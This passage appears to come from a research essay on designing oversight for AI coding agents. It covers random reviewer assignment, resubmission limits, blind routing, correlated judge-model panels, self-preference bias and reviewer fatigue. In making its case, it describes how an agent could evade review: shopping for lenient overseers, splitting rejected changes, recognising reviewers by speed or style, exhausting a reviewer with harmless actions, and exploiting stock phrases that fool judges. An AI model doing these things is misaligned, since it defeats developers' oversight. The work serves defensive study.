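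A review can fail for reasons unrelated to the work, such as a crash. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests recording the result as "indeterminate" and repeating the check, provided the record shows that neither the work nor the checker changed. The paper calls it "score-shopping" to repeat a check that ran properly until the work passes. By the same reasoning, a developer could replace a reviewer who falls ill before giving a verdict, but not one who has already rejected the work.

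### Why resubmissions go back to the same overseer

Suppose 11% of the overseers in the pool are lenient, and each rejection leads to a new random draw. The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives an 11% chance of reaching a lenient overseer in one attempt, 30% within three, 44% within five and 69% within ten.

Lenient overseers sometimes reject flawed work, and other overseers sometimes approve it. Suppose the lenient 11% of the pool approve 75% of flawed work and the rest approve 10%. A flawed change then has a 17% chance of approval on its first attempt, and a 61% chance within five attempts if each attempt gets a new random assignment. The lenient overseers would give almost half of these wrong approvals.

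If the change goes back to the same overseer, and that overseer always gives the same verdict on the same flaw, the chance stays at 17% however often the agent tries. But if the overseer's verdict varies independently between readings, five attempts raise the chance to 47%. The rule therefore works best with consistent overseers and needs a limit on attempts. An agent could get around the rule by splitting a rejected change in two, much as lawyers refile a suit with new plaintiffs, so the system should treat the parts as one submission.

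Unlimited attempts do the most harm on tasks the AI rarely gets right. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a system that keeps trying until a checker accepts an attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the accepted one is wrong is *b*/*s*, where *b* is the probability that an attempt is both wrong and accepted, and *s* is the probability that an attempt is accepted. If the overseers above also approve 95% of correct work, an AI that gets half of its attempts right would end up with a wrong answer approved 15% of the time. An AI that gets a tenth of them right would end up with one 62% of the time.

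A stricter rule can limit wrong approvals even when the AI adapts its answers during a review. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person runs a series of checks on a claim. Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/*q*, where *q* is an upper limit on the chance that the check passes a false claim. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/*δ*, and rejects it if any check fails. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most *δ*. If each check would pass a false claim at most 20% of the time, three passed checks give a score of 125, which exceeds the 100 needed for a *δ* of 1%. However, *q* is difficult to know, and the guarantee covers only one review, so an AI that can start again after each rejection gets another chance of up to 1% each time.

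When good work is assigned to a harsh overseer, sending it back to the same overseer can be unfair. A developer could allow one appeal, decided by majority vote of three overseers randomly drawn from the same pool. If 11% of a large pool is lenient, the chance that at least two of the three are lenient is only 3.4%.

### What the draw does to training

Random assignment can make overseers' mistakes harder to exploit, though the mistakes remain. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the programs and judge models that supply rewards. They concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas wrong approvals that an AI can learn to trigger may stop or ruin its progress.

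They summarise the effect of random errors with a number *J*, the approval rate for correct work minus the approval rate for incorrect work. Learning slows in proportion as *J* falls, and stops when *J* is zero. Of the three overseers in the experiment proposed earlier, the strictest has a *J* of 0.85 (95% minus 10%) and the most lenient 0.20 (95% minus 75%). Choosing among the three at random with equal odds gives 0.53. Random assignment is therefore much better than letting the AI drift to the lenient overseer, but worse than using the strict one alone. It is most useful when the developer doesn't know who is lenient, or when the strict overseer can't handle all the work.

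The best evidence for random assignment comes from an experiment in the survey that used simple arithmetic tasks and a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing a certain trigger. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to use it, and its true success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A trick that fools half the overseers in a pool would also work only half the time if overseers were assigned at random. But the model in this experiment could earn the reward honestly most of the time. If honest work were approved only one time in five, a trick that worked half the time would still earn the reward more often.

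Training sometimes also works when many of the rewards are wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 72% on a maths test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when none were reversed. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% were reversed.

A developer should draw one overseer at random for each group of answers to the same prompt, not one for each answer. Many training methods compare the answers in a group and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and another deserves 5, and a lenient overseer adds 2 points to everything. If that overseer scores both answers, the better one still comes out ahead, 8 to 7. If that overseer scores only the worse answer, the worse answer comes out ahead, 7 to 6. Gupta and Joshi's results fit this advice. When they reversed the rewards of up to 15%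 of whole groups, a model's best score stayed within 2 points of the error-free run, but reversing just 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

### Keeping expertise while randomising

If every overseer is equally likely to be drawn, a database change may go to someone who knows only interfaces. Scientific conferences have the same problem, because they want expert reviewers but don't want authors to arrange for a friend to review their paper. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, developed a method that limits the chance of a particular reviewer getting a particular paper while keeping the reviewers as expert as possible.

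Let *S*(*r*, *p*) be a score for how well overseer *r* matches piece of work *p*, and let *F*(*r*, *p*) be the probability of assigning that overseer to it. The method chooses the probabilities that maximise the expected total match,

Σ*r* Σ*p* *S*(*r*, *p*) · *F*(*r*, *p*)

subject to three constraints:

- Σ*r* *F*(*r*, *p*) = *ℓ* for each piece of work, so that each gets *ℓ* overseers
- Σ*p* *F*(*r*, *p*) ≤ *k* for each overseer, so that nobody gets more than *k* pieces
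- 0 ≤ *F*(*r*, *p*) ≤ *q* for each pair, where *q* is the cap

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The developer can also set the cap to zero for certain pairs, such as a judge model and work written by the same model.

In a made-up example, three reviewers must each take one of three code changes, and the cap is 50%. The table shows each pair's match score, followed by the probability that the linear programme gives it.

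| Reviewer | Database change | Interface change | Security change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 (50%) | 0.3 (0%) | 0.6 (50%) |
| Ben | 0.5 (50%) | 0.8 (50%) | 0.4 (0%) |
| Chloe | 0.6 (0%) | 0.4 (50%) | 0.9 (50%) |

Without a cap, each reviewer would take their best subject, for a total score of 2.6. With the cap, the expected total is 2.05, or 79% of that.

The next step turns the probabilities into an assignment. Drawing a name separately for each change could give one person all the work. Jecmen and colleagues' procedure instead finds a loop of undecided pairs and shifts probability around it, in a randomly chosen direction, until at least one pair reaches 0% or 100%. It repeats this until every pair is settled, weighting each random choice so that every pair keeps its intended probability overall. In the example, one coin toss settles every pair. Heads gives everyone their best subject,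 and tails gives Ana security, Ben the database and Chloe the interface.

Randomization usually lowers match quality less in a large pool, where there are more good substitutes. On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible match score. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) studied the method's use at the 2022 AAAI conference, which assigned 8,450 papers with a 52% cap. They estimated that a looser cap would have raised reviewers' self-reported expertise only slightly. The estimate depends partly on assumptions about reviews that nobody wrote, and self-reported expertise is an imperfect measure of how many mistakes reviewers catch.

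The cap also protects against manipulated match scores. Jecmen and colleagues simulated a dishonest reviewer who claimed to be interested in just one paper. Under the standard method, even the reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper could guarantee being assigned it this way, but the cap limited the chance to 50%. A coding agent could try something similar by describing an interface change in database terms, and the cap would limit its gain.

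A looser cap on the probability of any one pairing preserves more match quality but gives less protection. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that a cap of 90% kept at least 99.2% of the best possible match score on four datasets. With that cap, though, an AI would be almost sure to get its preferred overseer. The paper also tested the method from *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023), which rewards spreading the probability across several good reviewers. In a simulated conference with 20,000 papers, this method made about 780,000 pairings possible, compared with about 104,000 under the plain cap, and kept 98.0% of the best possible match score instead of 99.9%.

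Capping the probability of each pairing of overseer and work doesn't limit the total chance of drawing a lenient overseer. With a 25% cap, three lenient overseers could together have a 75% chance of getting a piece of work. If the developer knows who they are, it can cap their combined probability too, although replacing or retraining them would be better. The method also assigns a whole batch at once, whereas code changes arrive throughout the day. A company would have to collect them for an hour or so, or use a simpler draw weighted by expertise.

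### What a draw cannot fix

If most of the pool is lenient, a random draw will usually produce a lenient overseer. Random assignment also doesn't remove overseers' reasons to be lenient, which is why the audit reform in Gujarat combined it with changes to auditors' pay and checks on their work.

Picking a judge model at random gives little protection against a mistake that all the judges make. Gupta and Joshi describe judge models that approved an answer that was only a colon, and others that approved stock phrases used to open an answer. In one training run, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge rewarded them. If every judge model in the pool has this weakness, the trick works no matter which one is picked.

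An AI may also recognise the overseer after the draw and adapt to them, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did with its users. If the AI submits its work before the draw, it can't tailor the first version to the overseer. But comments on a rejected version may reveal who wrote them, and if the same overseer reviews the revisions, the AI has time to learn what that person overlooks. This is another reason to limit the number of attempts.

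### Calibrating the overseers

Under random assignment, the verdict on a particular piece of work depends partly on which overseer it gets, even if the pool is good. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), two judge models checked the same 30 papers written by AI research agents. On one set of criteria, the first passed 6 papers and the second passed 12, including 7 that the first had failed. They still ranked the agents in a similar order, so the choice of judge mattered more for single papers than for averages.

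Calibration can reduce these differences. The developer gives every overseer the same work, with known answers, then adjusts for how strict each one is. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that judge models use different parts of a 0-to-10 scale, so the researchers set a separate pass mark for each judge on each type of task. A score of 6 might then pass with one judge and fail with another.

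The adjustment should be tested on work that the developer didn't use to make it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge model whose developers refined its prompt on 15 software directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed with them 52% of the time.

Averaging several scores from the same judge model improves accuracy only modestly. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), going from one evaluation to sixteen raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random variation in a judge's scores, but it can't correct a consistent tendency to be lenient.

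### Panels of judge models

A panel seems like a natural way to reduce the luck of the draw. If overseers make mistakes independently, a majority of nine should be much more reliable than any one of them. Judge models often make the same mistakes, however. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel contains about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges.

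*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single judge scored 71.8% on this dataset and beat the panel on two others. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

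Using better models doesn't stop overseers from sharing errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, leading models from three different companies. Each was right in 91–93% of comparisons between two answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They shared errors about as often as different versions of Google's Gemini did.

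Jecmen and colleagues' method can prevent two reviewers from the same group, such as a university, from getting the same paper. A developer choosing a panel of judge models would most obviously group them by company, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that this would do little. The errors of small open-weight models were much less correlated with those of leading models (0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size on one dataset, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was more accurate than the three-company panel on a safety dataset (71.3% against 68.0%) but less accurate on the general one (91.5% against 93.3%), because the small models made more mistakes.

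A majority vote can make approval less trustworthy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight judge models. Suppose half of the answers are wrong, and each judge independently approves 95% of correct answers and 70% of plausible wrong ones. With one judge, 57.6% of approved answers are correct. A majority of three approves 99.3% of the correct answers but also 78.4% of the wrong ones, so only 55.9% of approved answers are correct. Voting lowers the share of approved answers that are correct if it increases wrong approvals by a larger factor than right ones. The judge models met this condition on the maths problems but not on a set of science questions, so a developer should test a panel on a small labelled sample before relying on it.

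### Auditing a random sample

Random assignment makes lenient overseers easier to find. If every reviewer is equally likely to get any change, they all see a similar mix of work, so their approval rates can be compared. If two reviewers have each seen 1,000 changes, and one approves 60% and the other 70%, the gap is almost five times what chance would typically produce.

Approval rates alone don't show which reviewer is right, so someone has to recheck a random sample of the work. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judge models agreed on 93.6% of runs when deciding whether an AI agent had cheated. Humans also labeled some runs, mostly difficult ones, and the judges' shared verdict matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases. The paper notes that a sample chosen for its difficulty can't show how accurate the judges are overall. If a careful expert rechecks 200 randomly chosen approvals and finds 10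 mistakes, the developer can estimate that 5% of approvals are wrong, give or take about 3 percentage points.

*Thumb on the scale* (2026), which takes lessons from the umpires of military wargames, recommends logging the reason for each verdict, auditing a sample, and reporting disagreement within a panel instead of averaging it away. It did not test most of its recommendations, but logged reasons would at least help an auditor see whether an overseer had looked at the faulty part of the work.

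### Limited human attention

A strict human reviewer may become less strict over a long queue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. An automatic guard decides which of 125 actions to send for review and lets the others through.

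When the reviewer stayed fresh for 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if the guard sent the reviewer everything, and 42% got through if it sent only the 64% that looked riskiest. When the reviewer stayed fresh for 50 reviews, the best share to send was 72%. These results follow from an assumed pattern of fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in real people. But Yu and colleagues found that GitHub reviewers approved more and commented less over time, which suggests that the problem is real.

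The simulation also shows how an AI could make a strict overseer lenient by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones and waiting for the reviewer to tire. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. When the guard sent 26%, the harmful action had no chance of approval until there were about 100 harmless ones. Random assignment therefore needs a workload limit that applies to each reviewer's total queue, not just to one agent's work.

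Judge models can shorten the queue by rejecting hopeless work first. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes tuning this filter to remove as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting very few valid ones. Human experts then check the rest. This suits random assignment well because the experts spend their time on plausible work, but it only helps if they don't treat passing the filter as evidence that the work is sound.

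### What a reviewer should be able to do

A reviewer who finds a fault could block the work, replace it or pass it to someone more senior. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested how much power to give a reviewing model. In each of 96 tasks, one AI chose among seven policies. It had to respect a limit that protected one party, then find the best policy for everyone within that limit. A second AI reviewed the choice.

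When the reviewer could replace any choice, it changed 85 of 96 correct ones to worse ones, and this happened with both models tested, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Ali then allowed a replacement only if the reviewer gave evidence that the original choice broke the limit and the new one didn't, and a program could check that evidence. Under this rule the reviewer spoiled no correct choices and fixed as many violations as before. But it could no longer improve choices that were allowed and weren't the best. In a second set of tasks, about selecting public projects, the rule reduced the success rate on such choices by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 88 for Mistral.

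Letting the reviewer keep, replace or escalate a decision worked for only one of the models. Qwen kept all 48 correct choices, while Mistral replaced them all. Neither ever escalated. Both are small models, and larger ones may use these options more sensibly.

The evidence rule would be risky if it applied to rejections in general. In Ali's tasks, a program could check every violation from a few numbers, and the original choice stood unless the reviewer proved a fault. Many faults in code are hard to prove, so a rule that ignored unproven doubts would itself be lenient. A better arrangement would let a reviewer block work on suspicion but require evidence before replacing it. The reviewer would have to name the suspected fault, and the block would last until the AI fixed the fault or the appeal panel overruled the reviewer.

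## Would hiding identities from the AI and its overseers help?

A random draw stops an AI from choosing its overseer, but the AI may still recognise whoever the draw picks, and the overseer may recognise the AI's work. Blind routing sends work for evaluation without revealing the overseer to the AI, the AI to the overseer, or both. An AI that doesn't know who its overseer is will find it harder to tailor its work to a lenient one. Hiding the AI's identity makes it harder for an overseer to favour particular AIs, for example by going easy on one that requested that overseer.

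### Hiding the overseer from the AI

Suppose any overseer approves the coding agent's careful work 95% of the time, while a lenient overseer approves its careless work 75% of the time and a strict one 10% of the time. Careful work takes longer, and training deducts the equivalent of 0.3 approvals for the extra time, so careful work earns 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65 on average. An agent that recognises its overseer does best by being careless with lenient overseers, which earns 0.75, and careful with strict ones.

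If 11% of the overseers in the pool are lenient and the agent can't tell which ones, careless work has an expected value of only 0.11 × 0.75 + 0.89 × 0.10, or about 0.17. The agent now does best by working carefully for everyone.

In this example, the concealment doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose some cue, such as a turn of phrase, correctly indicates whether the overseer is lenient or strict 90% of the time. Because lenient overseers are rare, an agent that sees the "lenient" cue still has only a 53% chance of facing one, and careful work remains the better choice. The cue would have to be right about 98% of the time before careless work became the better choice. But if half the pool were lenient, 85% accuracy would be enough.

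If more than about 85% of the overseers in the pool are lenient, the agent does best by being careless with everyone. Hiding the overseers' identities can't make the agent careful in that case, but it does expose the problem, because the few strict overseers then see the same careless work as the rest.

These numbers are made up, and no published experiment appears to have compared AIs trained with and without knowledge of their overseers. The indirect evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, whose chatbot learned to treat users differently based on cues in the conversation. Hiding the overseer's identity also doesn't stop an agent from resubmitting rejected work until someone approves it.

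### Arbitrators who know who appointed them

The best evidence on keeping overseers from knowing who chose them comes from arbitration, in which private individuals decide a dispute instead of a court. Each side typically appoints an arbitrator, who should be neutral but may favour that side. Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, a post by one of the researchers who studied this, gives two reasons. The first is the selection effect, in which each side looks for someone already inclined to agree with it. The second is the affiliation effect, in which being appointed by one side inclines the arbitrator towards it, perhaps unconsciously.

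The two are hard to separate in records of past disputes because nobody appoints arbitrators at random. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, therefore ran survey experiments with arbitration professionals around the world. Each participant read a short description of a hypothetical case and said how the parties should divide the arbitration costs. The researchers randomly told each participant either that one of the parties had appointed them or that the appointment was blind.

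Among 266 participants, those appointed by a party were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay. The participants had not been picked for their views, so selection can't explain the gap.

This is a large effect for one sentence of background. But the question was about costs, on which arbitrators have a lot of discretion, not about who should win. Professionals may also answer a short survey less carefully than they would decide a case they hear with two colleagues over years. The experiment is good evidence that affiliation matters, but weaker evidence of how often it changes the result of a real dispute.

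Under blind appointment, the parties still choose arbitrators, but the arbitrators don't learn who chose them. A chapter on *blind appointments in arbitration* argues that this is a promising way to reduce bias because it keeps the benefits of letting the parties help form the tribunal. However, a party can still appoint someone who already agrees with it.

A lenient overseer picked by an AI is still lenient if she doesn't know the AI picked her. Suppose the average reviewer approves 20% of flawed changes, and the agent's favourite reviewer approves 40%, or 50% when she knows that the agent asked for her. Hiding the request lowers her rate to 40%. Lowering the expected rate to 20% requires taking away the agent's choice, for example by drawing the reviewer at random.

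### Do judge models favour their own work?

Judge models may favour text that they or a related model wrote, even though they have no appointing party to please. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made this concern prominent with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the concern to related models, including those trained on text the judge had written. A coding agent could exploit this bias by sending its work to a judge model from its own family.

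A more recent benchmark, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern when it compared the verdicts of twelve judge models with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Judges favoured their own family in nine of the twelve pairings where the judge was related to the model that wrote an answer, especially on overall quality and on how natural the text sounded. The effect varied between languages.

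But a model can prefer its own answer without being biased. The answer may be better, or the model may be unable to see what is wrong with it, in which case the model would probably miss the same fault in anyone else's answer. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, accounted for the first possibility with reading-comprehension questions that had known answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged that it had beaten other models 73% of the time, when the true figure was 66%. Weaker models underrated themselves.

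*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) addressed the second possibility by correcting for mistakes a judge would make no matter who wrote the answer. On one set of maths problems, this reduced measured self-preference from 46.6% to 8.3% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 46.6% to 18.9% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Overall, the paper attributed roughly 90% of the self-preference it measured to judges' uncertainty about quality.

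Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each assembled 30 sets of story ingredients, picking 20 sentences per set from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 sets on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had assembled each one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. One of the Qwen models scored its own sets 0.90 points lower than the others.

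After adjusting for set quality and judge strictness, Chae and colleagues found no average self-preference (0.003 points). This figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Including them raised the estimate to 0.18 points, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed the effect to vary between judges.

The researchers then labelled each set with who had picked it, sometimes falsely. A set labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than the same set labelled as another language model's, whoever had really picked it. All ten judges showed this preference. In a follow-up with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. So a developer has good reason to remove authors' names before a judge model sees the work, even if the judge wouldn't recognise its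 own work without them.

### When a model reviews its own last message

A judge model can also infer authorship from where the work appears in a conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models on tasks such as reviewing code and rating the risk of actions on a computer. It compared the ratings models gave when the work appeared in a user's message with the ratings they gave when the same work appeared in their own earlier reply and the user then asked for a rating.

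Models often rated work more favourably when it appeared to be their own, and approved insecure code much more often. Occasionally, a model rated an action 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation but 0 when the action appeared to be its own. Letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce this leniency.

The effect was strongest when the model really had produced the work, which makes it easy to miss in testing. The chance that a code reviewer scored a random correct patch above a random incorrect one was 0.99 when another model had written the patches and 0.89 when the reviewer had written them itself. A developer who tested the reviewer only on stored patches from other models would have overestimated how well it judged its own.

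Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect in these experiments but a clear effect in Chae and colleagues' experiments. The difference may come from the tasks. A label has more room to influence the score when a model judges the appeal of a set of story ingredients, which is a matter of taste, than when it judges whether a patch works, which has a right answer.

### AI reviews of AI-written code on GitHub

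Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that Copilot itself reviewed about 96% of the Copilot-written pull requests on GitHub that received an AI review. These reviews don't look especially lenient, though one might expect them to if favouritism were strong in everyday use.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request from other products | Comments per pull request from its own product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
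| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

Three of the four reviewers left more comments on code written by their own product, though mostly because a minority of pull requests received a great many. This is weak evidence against favouritism. The pull requests differed in size, language and project, so Selvanayagam and Ghaleb warn against attributing the gap to who wrote the code. A reviewer can also leave many trivial comments and miss the serious fault, and two products may run on the same underlying model.

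They suggest a better test, in which researchers plant known faults in realistic pull requests, hide the source, and compare how many the same model, a related model and an unrelated one each catch.

### How the author's identity leaks

Removing the author's name from a pull request leaves many other clues to who wrote it. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of people who repeatedly review agents' code, used a dataset that identifies the agent behind a pull request with 94% precision from commit signatures, bot accounts and other metadata. Some coding agents add a line crediting themselves as co-author, or begin each branch name with the product's name. A standard submission form that strips these fields would remove these clues with little effort.

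Developers can also easily standardise where the work appears by running each evaluation in a new conversation, with the work in the user's message, as in the baseline condition of *Self-Attribution Bias*. This takes some extra computing time, which is why developers sometimes ask for the verdict in the same conversation instead.

Style is harder to remove. Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in a judge model's own answer with synonyms, then asked it to compare that answer with a competitor's. They focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. In those cases, models that claimed an answer as their own were much more likely to prefer it (a correlation of 0.63). The synonyms made judges less likely to recognise their own answers and more likely to pick the correct answer. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and edited answers.

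The improvement was modest. Among four additional judge models, accuracy in these cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, but three of the four were still wrong about two-thirds of the time. When cases where the judge's own answer was right are included, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest.

The researchers went further and had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. This increased both self-recognition and harmful self-preference. With no difference in style, the judge apparently identified its own answer by its content and preferred the answer it agreed with. Rewording can't hide an opinion that the judge shares without changing the content the judge is supposed to evaluate. Human arbitrators have a similar problem. A reader of the post on blind appointments pointed out that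 an arbitrator chosen for certain views can guess which side chose them once the parties begin to argue.

Rewriting also carries risks. When Mahbub and Feng had a separate model restyle code, the new version gave different results about 2% of the time, and they discarded those cases. A company can't discard 2% of its code changes, so it would have to run tests on both versions. A reviewer who saw only the restyled version also couldn't comment on confusing names or layout in the original. Paraphrasing therefore works better for a judge model that scores short answers than for a reviewer who approves code.

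During training, an AI might also learn to restore identifying clues that were removed. If a judge model gives slightly higher scores to text that resembles its own, training will push the AI towards that style, even if nobody intends this and neither model has ever seen the other's name. Using judges from several model families should weaken this pressure, unless they all favour the same style.

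### How the overseer's identity leaks

An agent can often tell AI reviewers apart by speed alone. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, the median time from opening a pull request to the first review was half a minute for Google's Gemini Code Assist, 2.6 minutes for OpenAI Codex and 17.7 minutes for Copilot. The agent can also look at the format of the comments. The review tool CodeRabbit, for example, starts its main comments with headings such as "Potential issue" and "Nitpick".

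The pipeline could release all verdicts after a fixed delay and have every overseer fill in the same short form. A separate model could reword free-text comments, although it might blur a technical point the author needs to understand. These measures seem likely to help, but there is little evidence on how well they work together.

A developer can at least measure how much identifying information remains after identities are hidden. Chae and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which of ten models had picked a set of story ingredients, and it was right 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A developer could train a similar classifier to identify overseers from their comments, using only what the agent sees. If the classifier does no better than chance, the agent will probably struggle too, although a capable agent may notice things that a simple classifier misses. If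 it does well, the agent might be able to exploit the differences between overseers' comments, but won't necessarily do so. Chae and colleagues' judges did not favour their own sets, even though a classifier could often identify which model had picked a set.

Repeated contact is the hardest clue to an overseer's identity to remove, because even an anonymous overseer becomes familiar over time. Rotating overseers helps by giving the agent fewer verdicts from which to learn each one's habits. Overseers can rotate between changes, but not between versions of the same change, so that a rejected change still goes back to the same overseer. Any pseudonym should also change at each rotation, or the agent will learn which habits go with which pseudonym.

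The evidence for rotation is mixed. Italy's audit reform ended reappointment and introduced the random draw at the same time, so we can't isolate the effect of rotation, and Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports. Rotation may not keep human reviewers alert either. Yu and colleagues found that approval rates rose. Rotation should help if reviewers were growing used to one agent, but it would make little difference if they were growing used to AI-written code in general.

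### What concealment costs

An overseer who doesn't know which agent made a change can't use that agent's track record. Suppose one agent gets 95% of its changes right and another gets 60% right, and an overseer approves 95% of correct changes and 10% of incorrect ones. Among approved changes, 0.6% of the first agent's are wrong, compared with 6.6% of the second's. An overseer who knew this, and knew which agent made each change, could check the second agent's work more closely.

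The pipeline can use the record without showing it to the reviewer. If it required two approvals for the second agent's changes, and the two reviewers made mistakes independently, the share of wrong approvals would fall to 0.7%. Real reviewers share some mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. But a poor record would still lead to more scrutiny, and reviewers couldn't excuse a fault because of a good record or a familiar name.

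Knowing which agent wrote the code can help the reviewer. On pull requests from Claude Code, 35% of CodeRabbit's comments suggested restructuring working code, compared with 10.5% on those from Copilot. The two agents may have been doing different kinds of work, so we can't conclude from these figures that they make different mistakes. If they do, hiding the author deprives the reviewer of a hint about where to look. The developer could instead give every reviewer the same checklist, covering the common faults of all the agents.

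Hidden evaluators are also harder to hold to account. The arbitration organisation CPR offers a procedure in which arbitrators don't learn which side selected them. Davis, a lawyer who welcomed the procedure, expected it to complicate interviewing candidates, disclosing who is on the tribunal and challenging an arbitrator. At the time, he knew of no reported case that had used it. Someone who objects to an arbitrator's conflict of interest has to know who the arbitrator is, and the objection may reveal who made the appointment.

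For AI feedback, the developer can hide the overseer's identity from the agent while keeping a full record for an auditor. The agent has no right to know who rejected its work, but a person affected by a decision may have a good claim to know who or what approved it. If the developer keeps no such record, or never compares the verdicts, an agent that has learned from thousands of them could end up knowing more about the overseers than the developer does. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) studies a similar imbalance, in which firms know more than consumers when they select arbitrators.

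Asking hidden overseers to explain each verdict only partly makes up for not knowing who they are. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judge models can write explanations that fully support their verdicts even when people disagree with them. An auditor who checked only whether the reasons matched the decision would pass such a judge. To catch it, the auditor would have to send work with known faults through the same blind process, then use the sealed record to identify the overseers who approved it.

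## When is it worth letting an AI choose its overseer?

Random assignment and blind routing stop an AI from using information about its overseers, but some of that information could help the developer. Suppose the coding agent has changed how a database locks its records. It may have information that the locking is the risky part of the change, and that only two of the company's twelve reviewers have ever fixed a locking fault. A reviewer chosen at random might approve the change without understanding it.

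Researchers who study how AI systems learn goals from human feedback have treated choosing whom to ask as a way for the system to learn faster. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a problem of experimental design, in which a learner with a limited budget chooses both the questions and the people who answer them, known as teachers.

### Why a less reliable teacher can be more useful

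Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, studied a learner that finds out how much people value different items by asking teachers which of two they prefer. Each teacher has a rationality *β*, which measures how reliably they pick the better item. If A is worth *d* points more than B, a teacher prefers A with probability

*P*(A) = 1/(1 + e^−*βd*)

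A teacher with a *β* of 0 answers at random, while one with a very high *β* almost always picks the better item. The teachers share the same goal and differ only in how often they pick the worse item.

To choose a teacher, the learner considers the answers each one might give and estimates how wrong its own beliefs would be after each answer. It averages these errors, weighted by the probability of each answer, and asks the teacher with the lowest average. If the learner measures error by squared distance, this is the teacher whose answer should leave the smallest variance in its beliefs.

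The table gives a made-up example with two teachers. In each row, the learner considers two possible values of *d* equally likely.

| Possible values of *d* | Variance before asking | Expected variance after asking a careful teacher (*β* = 4) | Expected variance after asking an error-prone teacher (*β* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or −2 | 4.00 | 0.01 | 1.68 |
| 1 or 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

In the first row, the learner doesn't know which item is better, and the careful teacher's answer almost removes that uncertainty. In the second, the learner knows that A is better but not by how much. The careful teacher will say "A" whatever the gap, so the learner gains almost nothing from asking. The error-prone teacher picks B 27% of the time if the gap is 1 point but only 5% of the time if it is 3, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often the teacher is wrong.

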